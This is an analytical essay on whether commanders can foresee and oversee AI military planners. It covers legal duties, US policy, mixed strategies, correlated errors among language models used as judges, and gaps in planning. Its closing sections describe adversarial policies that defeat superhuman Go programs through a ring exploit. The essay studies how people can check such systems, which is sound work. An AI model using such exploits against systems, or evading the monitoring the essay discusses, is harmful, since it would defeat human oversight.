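The essay predates today's language models, and its account of machine learning as a way to make prediction easier is open to the objection that a planner could learn to predict the commander's judgments too. With enough records of how she has traded time against losses, it could estimate what she would choose at the ford. Her judgment may also be poor, and Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves cite a large psychological literature on the obstacles to clear judgment, especially when lives are at stake.

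But past choices are a good guide to new ones only if the situations are similar, and an unforeseen decision point may be unlike anything in the records. Even a good estimate of what the commander would have wanted yesterday can be out of date if her government opened ceasefire talks this morning. Her poor judgment under stress is a reason to give her better advice and more time, and to set some values before the operation, when she is calmer. If she has already decided that arriving on time is worth 100 casualties, the planner can apply that figure at the ford without asking her. The economic argument therefore supports having people decide how much outcomes are worth, but not necessarily having them make every decision that depends on those values.

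### The legal duty to anticipate effects

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with that law, particularly the rules that protect civilians, because their effects are difficult to predict and limit. The person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

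Three rules create the difficulty. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander who has no idea what her order will lead to cannot compare those two forecasts. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target or choosing another weapon. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on these rules, applies its detailed precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which makes planning a legal responsibility as well as a military one.

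William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, examines what this means for AI in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He asks whether an attack can be lawful if nobody can predict the outcome of the AI process behind it or establish with acceptable reliability that it complies with proportionality. Good test results may not settle the question, because a system can give the right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He also asks whether linking several AI systems makes the whole impossible to explain. That question applies to any planner made of several language-model agents, such as the Chinese prototype IFPV.

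Boothby does not conclude that all such systems are unlawful. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests that they set thresholds according to a system's function and the likely consequences of failure. Testers would have to reproduce the kinds of data and tasks the system will meet in use. They would also have to list everything that can make it go wrong, including bias, a misread task, deception by the AI and enemy hacking, and test for each. This is especially hard for a planner, whose task is to keep working in situations that nobody anticipated.

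A planner that only issues orders carries out no attack itself, so the strength of the legal argument depends on who receives them. Suppose it orders a battery to shell a crossroads. If people operate the guns, their officer still has legal duties and can refuse if she sees civilians there. But her check is incomplete, because she can't weigh the military advantage without knowing why the planner ordered the shelling. If the order goes to autonomous weapons, there may be nobody after the commander to weigh that advantage against the harm to civilians, and the judgment then depends on what the commander could foresee when approving the operation. Moving the column through the village is not an attack, but the Protocol also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally.

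A colonel who orders a battalion to clear a valley can't say which houses it will fire on, but that doesn't make her order unlawful. One argument for treating an autonomous planner differently is that soldiers apply the law themselves as they advance and are personally answerable for what they do, whereas a planner cannot be. In the Lieber Institute article, Boothby accepts that people make mistakes, probably more of them as war speeds up, but argues that others can identify, understand and learn from those mistakes. With an AI process, they may be unable to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong.

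That second reply is weaker for a planner whose decisions staff can rerun. A rerun may show that the planner would have avoided the village if the bridge had been standing, but it may not reveal how it weighed the two. The point about personal responsibility is stronger. It also suggests a practical limit: the fewer people between the planner's order and the shot, the more of the order's effects the commander has to anticipate herself.

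### What slower decisions cost

The main practical objection to all three arguments is that waiting for a person can lose a battle. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised without public announcement in April 2026, envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. The doctrine also states that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". Boothby expects a state fighting for survival to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage, even if some interpretations of the law would forbid it.

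Bloomberg News reports that, alongside its endorsement, the doctrine warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Speed matters more for some decisions than for others. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, but they can decide long before it appears that they want it shot down. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the judgment is already defined. If a column is three hours from the turning for the ford, an officer can spend ten minutes on the decision without delaying it. A government seldom has to decide in seconds whether to enter a neutral country, and a wrong decision could widen the war.

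Delay does more damage when it builds up over many small decisions, as it did with the 30 route changes. People in a besieged town might die during ten hours of delay caused by the headquarters' caution, and anyone who wants to limit delegation has to count those deaths. That risk is a reason to prefer selective checks to a general requirement for approval. Goldfarb and Lindsay also doubt that AI will make wars faster overall, since quicker operations need more coordination between units and allies, and an opponent who can't match a fast machine has reason to drag the war out. Their forecast is based on economic reasoning and military history, and it is of little help to a brigade already under attack. If both sides let their planners react to each other at machine speed, they also risk accidents.

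### Rules written with weapons in mind

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board. The design of these systems must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. When the revision came out, Breaking Defense reported that it sets requirements but does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

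A planner that sends orders to human crews appears to fall outside the directive, unless the Pentagon treats the planner as part of the weapons it directs. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system in its own right, but acknowledges that this would require a new definition of an autonomous weapon. Even then, the directive might cover only the planner's targeting, and not its choice of roads, reserves and timing.

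On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive that Nichols discusses within 90 days and to review it annually afterwards. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that the rewrite would be hasty. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. The deadline was 3 September, so the directive's 2023 wording may no longer apply.

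The memorandum is broader than the directive. It requires the American military and intelligence agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt, which would include a planner, is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. But none of the four terms means that someone can predict what the system will do. Controllability, for example, is "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A planner could meet both definitions and still send the column through the village. It would be pursuing its given objectives, and its commander could correct it only after noticing.

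The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 comes closer to requiring foresight. According to Liang, its rules on autonomous weapons and military AI would require systems to work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Operators would need ways to supervise and stop the systems, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of how the systems select targets. A separate register would list failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a planner, the near misses might be the most useful entries, since a plan that an officer stops in time leaves no damage to investigate.

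The same Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and a proposed budget cut would take two-thirds of the funding from the office that would oversee the testing. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a final bill, so the Senate's wording may not become law.

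The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* recounts how the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The company ruled out only those two uses, so its refusal did not cover planning a campaign for human forces, although a mistake there could affect far more people than a mistake by a single weapon.

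International talks have also concentrated on weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but left its legal status open. The conference gave them two more years to develop it. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they may recommend a binding protocol, though the conference gave no mandate to negotiate one. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules quickly, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the conference could act only by consensus.

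The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restricts the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would turn the argument about foresight into a rule that people may not use a weapon if they can't anticipate what it will do. But the ban would apply only to weapons, which in these talks generally means systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. A planner that recommends targets to a gun crew does not fit that description, but one that chooses targets and passes them directly to self-guided munitions might, if the experts treat the planner and the munitions as one system. Rules that consider each component separately could fail to cover this arrangement.

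### Nuclear decisions

Governments have done the most to limit delegation in decisions about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political commitments rather than treaties. The Senate draft would write part of this principle into American law by forbidding the use of AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that it would not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, whereas a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

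Boothby's reasoning supports a stricter rule for decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons, or whether a state should resort to force at all, than for other decisions. He suggests that a system used for either might need to score ten on a zero-to-ten scale of trustworthiness. Testing is unlikely to show that any planner meets that standard, since nobody can test every situation in which the decision might arise.

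The wording of these commitments determines whether they apply to a planner that only gives advice. The 2022 promise could apply, because a planner that assesses an attack or drafts a president's options may be critical to informing the decision. The 2024 agreement and the Senate draft concern the decision itself, so a leader could rely heavily on a planner's recommendation and still comply. Biden's guidance on AI in national security also covered actions that inform a president's nuclear decision. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded his policy "and associated guidance". Its public text does not replace that rule, although the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

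A planner running a conventional campaign could also make nuclear war more likely, even with no role in nuclear operations. It might propose bombing a radar that threatens the brigade's aircraft but that the enemy also uses to detect a nuclear attack. The strike could be lawful and militarily sound, and people would still control every nuclear weapon on both sides. The choice of that target would fall under the ordinary rules for conventional operations, not the commitments on nuclear use.

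## Whether it is enough to foresee results rather than moves

A commander opening an air campaign cannot list every target her autonomous planner might propose, and one of them may be a radar that the enemy also uses to detect a nuclear attack. Advocates of mission command want her to get to know the planner as she knows her officers. Their critics want her to make any decision herself if she cannot foresee its consequences. A third view is that she can rely on the planner without predicting its moves, as long as she can predict their results.

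### The chess argument

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and AI safety, uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, to explain how people can foresee a result without foreseeing the moves that lead to it. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as it did by making the predicted move. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known all its moves in advance. They did know that it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat most people. As a chess program gets stronger, its users become more confident about how the game will end, even though they are less sure of its next move.

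Arbital adds an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer gives every legal move a probability. RandomBlue picks its move at random with exactly those probabilities, so the observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs. She still expects Deep Blue to do much better than RandomBlue, since she believes Deep Blue picks moves because they lead to victory. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, the move probably has an advantage she missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

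A commander whose planner turns the relief column into the forest has to decide whether the planner is malfunctioning. Suppose it malfunctions on one day in 20, and gives a strange-looking order on half of those days but on only one in 50 of the days when it works properly. Over 1,000 days she would see 25 strange orders from malfunctions and 19 from normal operation, so a strange order would more likely than not be a fault. If the planner malfunctioned on only one day in 200, about 11% of strange orders would be faults. She should halt the planner in the first case and probably be patient in the second, and she can learn which case she is in only from the planner's record. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* warns that a system can be hard to predict simply because it searches options that people rarely consider, even if it is less competent than people overall.

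Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes clear that the chess argument concerns prediction without a machine's help. A reader of that entry objects that someone with enough paper and time could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand. Staff can do something similar by running a copy of the planner on the reports they expect tomorrow and reading its orders. That helps only as far as they can guess the reports, and they may not think to include an enemy company that offers to surrender at the ford. The argument also fails for very simple problems. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't surprise anyone who knows the game, and a planner that schedules five lorries on one road may have a single best answer that staff can find themselves.

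### What the argument assumes about the planner

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had built it to win under the rules of chess. A commander has to rely more on the planner's record. Arbital suggests that if one short description fits the results of an agent's past actions, an observer might take that description as the agent's goal and expect similar results in future. But twenty exercises in which the column arrived on time fit more than one description. The planner may be trying to relieve the garrison or to reach a point on the map before the clock runs out. The commander will learn which only when the two goals call for different actions, for example when the garrison has already broken out and is waiting ten kilometres away.

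The argument also assumes that the planner is competent in its current setting. Success in relieving coastal towns is weak evidence that it will succeed in a mountain campaign. Competence also depends on the opponent. Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to beat an amateur, but they had no reason to expect it to beat a second Deep Blue. If both armies have planners of about the same strength, neither commander can predict the moves or use the chess argument to forecast the result.

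Even a justified forecast of victory leaves out much of what a commander cares about. A chess game has the same result whether the winner lost two pieces or ten, but a commander also cares about her losses and the people who live where the battle is fought. If the planner's goal is wrongly specified, like the one that left out the village on the logging track, competence makes matters worse. A strong planner would find the track, which a weak one might never find, so the commander could be more confident of an outcome that she would have forbidden.

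According to *Vinge's Principle*, someone who approves the design of a more capable agent cannot examine each future action, so the approval has to depend on statements about all of them. One such statement is "Every order passes a check against the neutral border." A commander can add limits like this to a forecast of results without knowing any of the orders, but they guard only against harms that somebody has thought of.

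### Choosing a road at random

The threat of an ambush is a reason for the planner to use a mixed strategy, and the right probabilities follow from the chances of getting through. Suppose a convoy can take route A or route B, and an ambusher can cover only one of them. These are the convoy's chances of arriving:

| | Ambusher covers A | Ambusher covers B |
|---|---|---|
| **Convoy takes A** | 0.3 | 0.9 |
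| **Convoy takes B** | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Route A is the better road, but if the planner always takes it and the enemy finds out, the enemy waits in ambush there and the chance of arriving falls to 0.3. Always taking B has the same result. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) gives the simplest case of this weakness, a player who always chooses rock and loses every time to an opponent who knows it.

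Let p be the probability that the planner chooses A. If the ambusher covers A, the convoy arrives with probability 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), which is 0.7 − 0.4p. If the ambusher covers B, it arrives with probability 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), which is 0.3 + 0.6p. The first expression falls as p rises, and the second grows. An ambusher who knows p will cover whichever road gives the convoy the lower figure, so the planner does best where the two are equal:

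0.7 − 0.4p = 0.3 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.4.

Both expressions then equal 0.54. A cleverer planner could not do better against a good ambusher, who can hold the convoy to 0.54 on either road by covering A with probability 0.6. The mix uses the better road less than half the time because the ambusher has more reason to cover it.

A planner can do better than this guarantee when the enemy is careless. If the ambusher tosses a coin, always taking A would get the convoy through with probability 0.6, compared with 0.54 for the mix. A planner with good evidence of the enemy's habits can exploit them, but doing so gives it a pattern that the enemy could find.

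The commander can know all these figures before the operation, and if the route is drawn early and shared with her privately, she can also know which road the convoy will take. But if she distrusts route A and overrules half of the draws that select it, the convoy will take A only one time in five. An ambusher who notices will cover B, and the convoy's chance of arriving will drop to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42. She can reasonably stop a convoy because of a landslide that is missing from the planner's data, but if she overrules a draw because the road looks wrong to her, she again gives the enemy a pattern to exploit.

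The forecast is much more useful for a campaign than for a single convoy. Out of 100 convoys, about 54 should arrive, and the number would fall outside 44 to 64 only about one time in 20. For one convoy carrying the town's last medical supplies, a 0.54 chance of arriving is little better than a coin toss. If that convoy is lost, an inquiry should ask whether the probabilities were right and whether the draw was fair, because the road was chosen at random.

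### Obscuro's results and risks

Obscuro is a program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) explain in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* why Obscuro has to randomize its moves. An opponent who knew a player's fixed strategy would in effect be playing ordinary chess, able to see every piece, while the player still saw only part of the board.

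In 10,000 games against itself, Obscuro opened as White with the queen's pawn 66.4% of the time and with the c-pawn beside it 29.6% of the time. As Black, it played its most common first move in only 32.5% of games, so even the best single guess would be wrong about two times in three. The results of its games against people were much easier to forecast, since Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varying skill and 16 of 20 against the top-ranked player.

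Its designers let it choose randomly among at most three of its most probable moves, and only when it calculates that doing so is safe. With these limits, it scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against a version without them. In this game, at least, a strong player needed some randomness but did worse with too much, so a commander shouldn't assume that a less predictable planner is a better one.

Some of Obscuro's tactics would alarm a commander. In an endgame where it was slightly behind, it found a rook sacrifice that had an even chance of winning at once but would leave it well behind if it failed. From a losing position against the top-ranked player, it sent its queen across the board to attack the enemy king, leaving its own king exposed, and won. Zhang and Sandholm regard such calculated risks as part of strong play. All losses count the same in chess, so a player who is already losing gives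 up little by gambling. A losing army can still save most of its soldiers by retreating, but a planner whose goal distinguishes only between victory and defeat would have no reason to retreat.

### Language models and random choice

Obscuro calculates its move probabilities and then uses them to draw a move at random in ordinary code. A planner built on a language model may not do either step reliably. In the games reported in *Failure to Mix* (2025), models could work out the correct mixed strategy and then fail to follow it.

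*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models on a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Without a randomising tool, the models made nearly the same choice every time, and the size of their own prize and the order of the options influenced that choice. When the experimenters told them what probabilities to use, the models usually chose the likelier option. A planner with this habit, told to take route A with probability 0.4 and route B with probability 0.6, would send almost every convoy along B. Its commander could easily predict this, and so could the ambusher. In the experiment, an opponent needed relatively few observations to gain an advantage.

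Showing the models their earlier choices did not help, because they began to alternate or to fill quotas. An external randomiser largely fixed the draw, but it did not ensure that the models chose the right probabilities, and some models did not use it when their own prize rose. *Do Language Models Mix?* therefore recommends that a principal assess the choice of strategy separately from its execution. For the convoys, staff could check the arrival chances and the calculation of p themselves and leave the draw to a separate program. They could then check the log, which should show about 20 of 50 convoys on route A.

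### Agreement in place of explanation

The commander still cannot tell from any of this whether the planner is competent in the war she is fighting. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) propose comparing several planners to find out. Hill is a professor at the US Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer responsible for fires at Army Cyber Command. They begin with Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863. Grant abandoned his supply lines and marched between two enemy forces to attack the city from behind. William Sherman, a very capable general, expected a disaster but followed Grant's orders, and Vicksburg fell.

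Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to put commanders in Sherman's position. They argue that people will find more original strategies harder to understand. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which masters first took for a mistake. They do not think explanations will solve the problem, because a system can produce a plausible account that has little to do with its actual computation, and a commander in battle has no time to check it. They also cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders took longer to decide because they questioned the system's logic.

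Their alternative is based on artillery practice, in which a battery fires only when independently calculated firing data match within a set tolerance. In "calibration by consensus", several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem, and the commander trusts a plan if they converge on it. In "calibration by disagreement", conflicting plans are a warning of bad data, hidden bias or erratic behaviour, and a person steps in. Both checks run at machine speed, so the commander sees only the plans that pass and the conflicts that need her attention.

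An advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to understand a model's inner workings. It could also catch the occasional bizarre error that only one system makes. But the artillery comparison is weaker than it first appears. Two firing solutions for the same gun and target should agree, and gunners can measure any difference between them in metres. No such scale exists for the difference between a coastal march and a landing by sea. Gunners can also see where the first shell lands and correct their aim. When planners disagree before an operation, there is no comparable result to observe.

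Vicksburg is also a poor example for the remedy. If the three systems had been Grant, Sherman and another orthodox general, they would not have agreed on Grant's plan. Because they disagreed, the plan would have gone to a human commander who, by Hill and Blair's own account, might be unable to judge it. The check would tend to hold back the unusual plans that, for Hill and Blair, make AI valuable. Sherman went along with the plan because he knew and trusted Grant, which is closer to the argument for long acquaintance with a planner than to the argument for a vote.

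Agreement also cannot correct a flaw in a goal that the planners share. Three planners whose instructions all omit villages could agree on the logging track, which would make the commander more confident in the wrong plan.

### How often systems err together

The value of agreement depends on whether the systems make their mistakes independently. If three planners are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or one in 1,000. If half of each planner's errors instead come from one shared cause, such as a mistaken idea in their training data, that cause makes all three wrong in 5% of cases. Their other errors rarely coincide, so all three are wrong together in about 50 cases per 1,000.

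The shared errors also make the panel look more reliable. If errors were independent, some planners would be right and others wrong in about 27% of cases. With the shared cause, this happens in only 14%, so the commander hears of fewer conflicts. If planners that are wrong together also choose the same wrong plan, about 6% of unanimous plans are wrong, compared with 0.14% under independence. Adding planners would not help if the same cause affected them too, because even ten would all be wrong in 5% of cases.

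No public measurement covers independent military planners, but researchers have measured how often language models err together on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well three models from competing companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times its overall error rate. The corresponding figure in the planner example is about 53%, so the example's assumption that half of the errors share a cause would, if anything, understate how often these models err together on this task.

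Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4 judges. However many judges were added at that correlation, the number would stay below 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8. It measures how much independent evidence the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

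In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found much the same with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagree.

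Better planners would make fewer mistakes, but comparing them with one another might catch a smaller share of those that remained. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

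A headquarters could try to make its models' errors more independent by mixing strong models with weaker ones, though the weaker ones also make more errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while three of the leading models, each from a different company, reached 93.3% on the same questions. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better than the three.

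Planning differs from these tests in a way that favours Hill and Blair, because a planner can go wrong in many more ways than a judge who must choose between two answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that in open-ended problems wrong answers may scatter while right ones converge, so a vote can succeed even if most individual answers are wrong. But it also found that a model often concentrates on a single wrong answer, and more samples from that model then reinforce the mistake.

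*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives the most favourable evidence, since agreement between models could identify correct reasoning better than software trained to check it. The whole panel gave the same answer on six problems and was marked wrong. The models were in fact right on two of these, and on the other four they shared a convention or a modelling assumption, such as reporting a quantity of heat per mole. Planners trained on the same field manuals could similarly share assumptions, such as that an army does not abandon its supply lines.

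Even very different systems will fail together if they receive the same bad information. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reviews an older attempt to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. In one experiment, the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later work identified ambiguities and omissions in the specification as an important source of shared faults. For planners, the commander's guidance and the intelligence reports they all read serve as the specification. A false report that the inland bridge is standing would mislead three planners as easily as one, and an enemy would have good reason to plant it. The review also cites work in which using several versions usefully improved reliability even though the versions weren't fully independent. A panel of planners that catches half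 of the serious errors may therefore be worth having, provided the commander doesn't treat its agreement as near certainty.

### When good plans differ

Disagreement is harder to interpret than agreement, because a military problem may have several good solutions. If the coast road, the inland road and the landing are equally good, and three competent planners each choose one at random, all three will agree only one time in nine. The other eight times, the commander would see a conflict even though no planner had made a mistake. Mixed strategies have the same effect. Two planners that both use the correct mix for the convoy will draw the same road only 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). In this case, the staff should compare the planners' probabilities and ignore the draws.

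Disagreement can still be a useful warning. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first model's answer and measures how unlikely the answer is according to the second model. This identified likely errors without needing the right answers, though the signal seemed to weaken when the second model was not clearly more capable than the first. It could also penalise a correct answer for unfamiliar wording. A planner that reviews another's plan might similarly flag a sound plan because it is unusual.

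The commander also can't tell from a warning which planner to believe. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models had the right answer. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Staff could learn more from a disagreement between planners by having each one assess the others' plans, using the same measures of arrival, losses and harm to civilians. If three planners propose different roads but all give each road about an 80% chance of getting the column through, the choice of road hardly matters. If two give the inland road 80% and the third gives it 30%, the lower estimate may reflect a report about the bridge that the other two did not use, and an officer can look for that report.

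## How decisions arise that nobody planned for

An officer can look for a missing report about the bridge because the staff already know that the bridge matters. Other decisions, such as whether to accept the surrender at the ford, arise from things nobody had listed. These unforeseen decisions have several sources, and a faster computer helps a great deal with some of them but not at all with others.

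### More situations than anyone can list

Suppose each side has ten options in each turn of an operation. That makes 10 × 10 = 100 combinations a turn, and 100⁶, or a trillion, possible sequences over six turns. A computer checking a million sequences a second would need about twelve days to examine them all. With a seventh turn, it would need more than three years.

The number of possible sequences overstates the problem, because many are foolish and many others lead to the same place, so one branch of the plan can cover thousands of them. A planner can also work out its answer when a situation arises, as a chess program does in positions that nobody listed, so it may respond well to a decision point that the staff never foresaw. But the commander has not seen it do so, and she can check only a tiny share of the cases beforehand.

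Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, thinks it is misleading to call complex autonomous systems unpredictable, since they may behave predictably and safely in most conditions. However, nobody can verify their behaviour in all conditions. For example, when eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. The line's position was known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

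### The odds over a whole operation

Even good branches leave gaps, and the gaps add up over an operation. If an operation has 14 decision points and the prepared branches cover 95% of what might happen at each, weighted by likelihood, the chance that they cover what happens at all 14 is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. In about half of such operations, the planner would face at least one decision that no branch provides for. To have a 90% chance of avoiding this, the staff would have to raise coverage at each point to about 99.25%.

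These figures are illustrative and assume that a gap at one decision point doesn't affect the chance of a gap at the next. War often breaks that assumption, because an enemy who fights in an unexpected way will probably surprise the staff repeatedly. Suppose four operations in five go roughly as expected, with 99% coverage at each point, while the fifth has only 79%. Average coverage is still 95%, and the chance of meeting no gaps rises to about 70%, but the fifth operation meets about three gaps on average. Whatever the pattern, with average coverage of 95% at 14 points, the chance of a gap-free operation is between 30% and 95%.

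### Facts that are hidden or false

Staff may have listed a situation and still not know that they are in it. The relief column's plan has a branch for a broken bridge. If the scouts report the bridge intact but the enemy has mined it, the column faces a decision that headquarters thought it had already settled.

Scharre describes a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 2 April, an American Patriot air defence battery detected an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The crew brought the battery to "ready", thinking this would only prepare it to fire. They had forgotten, or did not know, that it was in automatic mode, in which "ready" allowed it to fire at any active threat. The battery launched a missile, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

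Better data might have prevented this, but Brenner (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that the data needed to avoid surprise is often unavailable. His reasons include the difficulty of collecting it, corruption, legal limits, barriers between levels of classification, and enemy AI systems that plant false signals. He expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts, but not to eliminate strategic surprise, because people will still misread good information and politics will still distort intelligence.

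Sometimes the other side has the missing fact and no reason to reveal it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Doctrine required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack. He judged that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction instead. He was right. Soviet satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Moscow had a hotline to Washington, but Scharre points out that an American denial would have been worthless, since Washington would have denied a real attack too.

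### An enemy who looks for the gaps

The 49% figure doesn't account for an enemy who steers the operation towards situations that the branches omit. If this lowers coverage to 80%, the chance that the branches cover all 14 decision points is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, and the planner can expect almost three gaps. The 4% is again calculated as if the decision points were independent, which is doubtful because an enemy who finds one gap will try to use it again.

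Even a very strong system can lose badly to an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, running at superhuman settings. The attacker played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, because KataGo wrongly evaluated the ring as safe. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

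KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo defended well against the original attacker, but a new attacker that used a larger ring won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. It did so even when KataGo ran 65,536 steps of search before each move, about a thousand times as many as it needs for superhuman play.

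The researchers also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against what it found. KataGo then lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing used for the defender, won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The remaining defence, a program with a different type of neural network, lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker at 65,536 steps.

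More search nearly fixed one weakness but left others. *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of this work, reports an intermediate case in which sixteen times as much search cut an attacker's wins from 65% to 27%. Since then, nobody appears to have published a Go defence that works against newly trained attackers.

A wartime enemy would have a harder job than the attackers in Tseng and colleagues' study, who could query KataGo's network freely and play against a frozen copy. The enemy would see only what the planner's forces do, unless it stole a copy of the planner. But Wang and colleagues found that their attack also worked on Go programs it had not trained against, so an enemy might practise on a similar commercial model. Go also favours the defender more than war does, because both players see the whole board and each turn allows only a limited set of moves.

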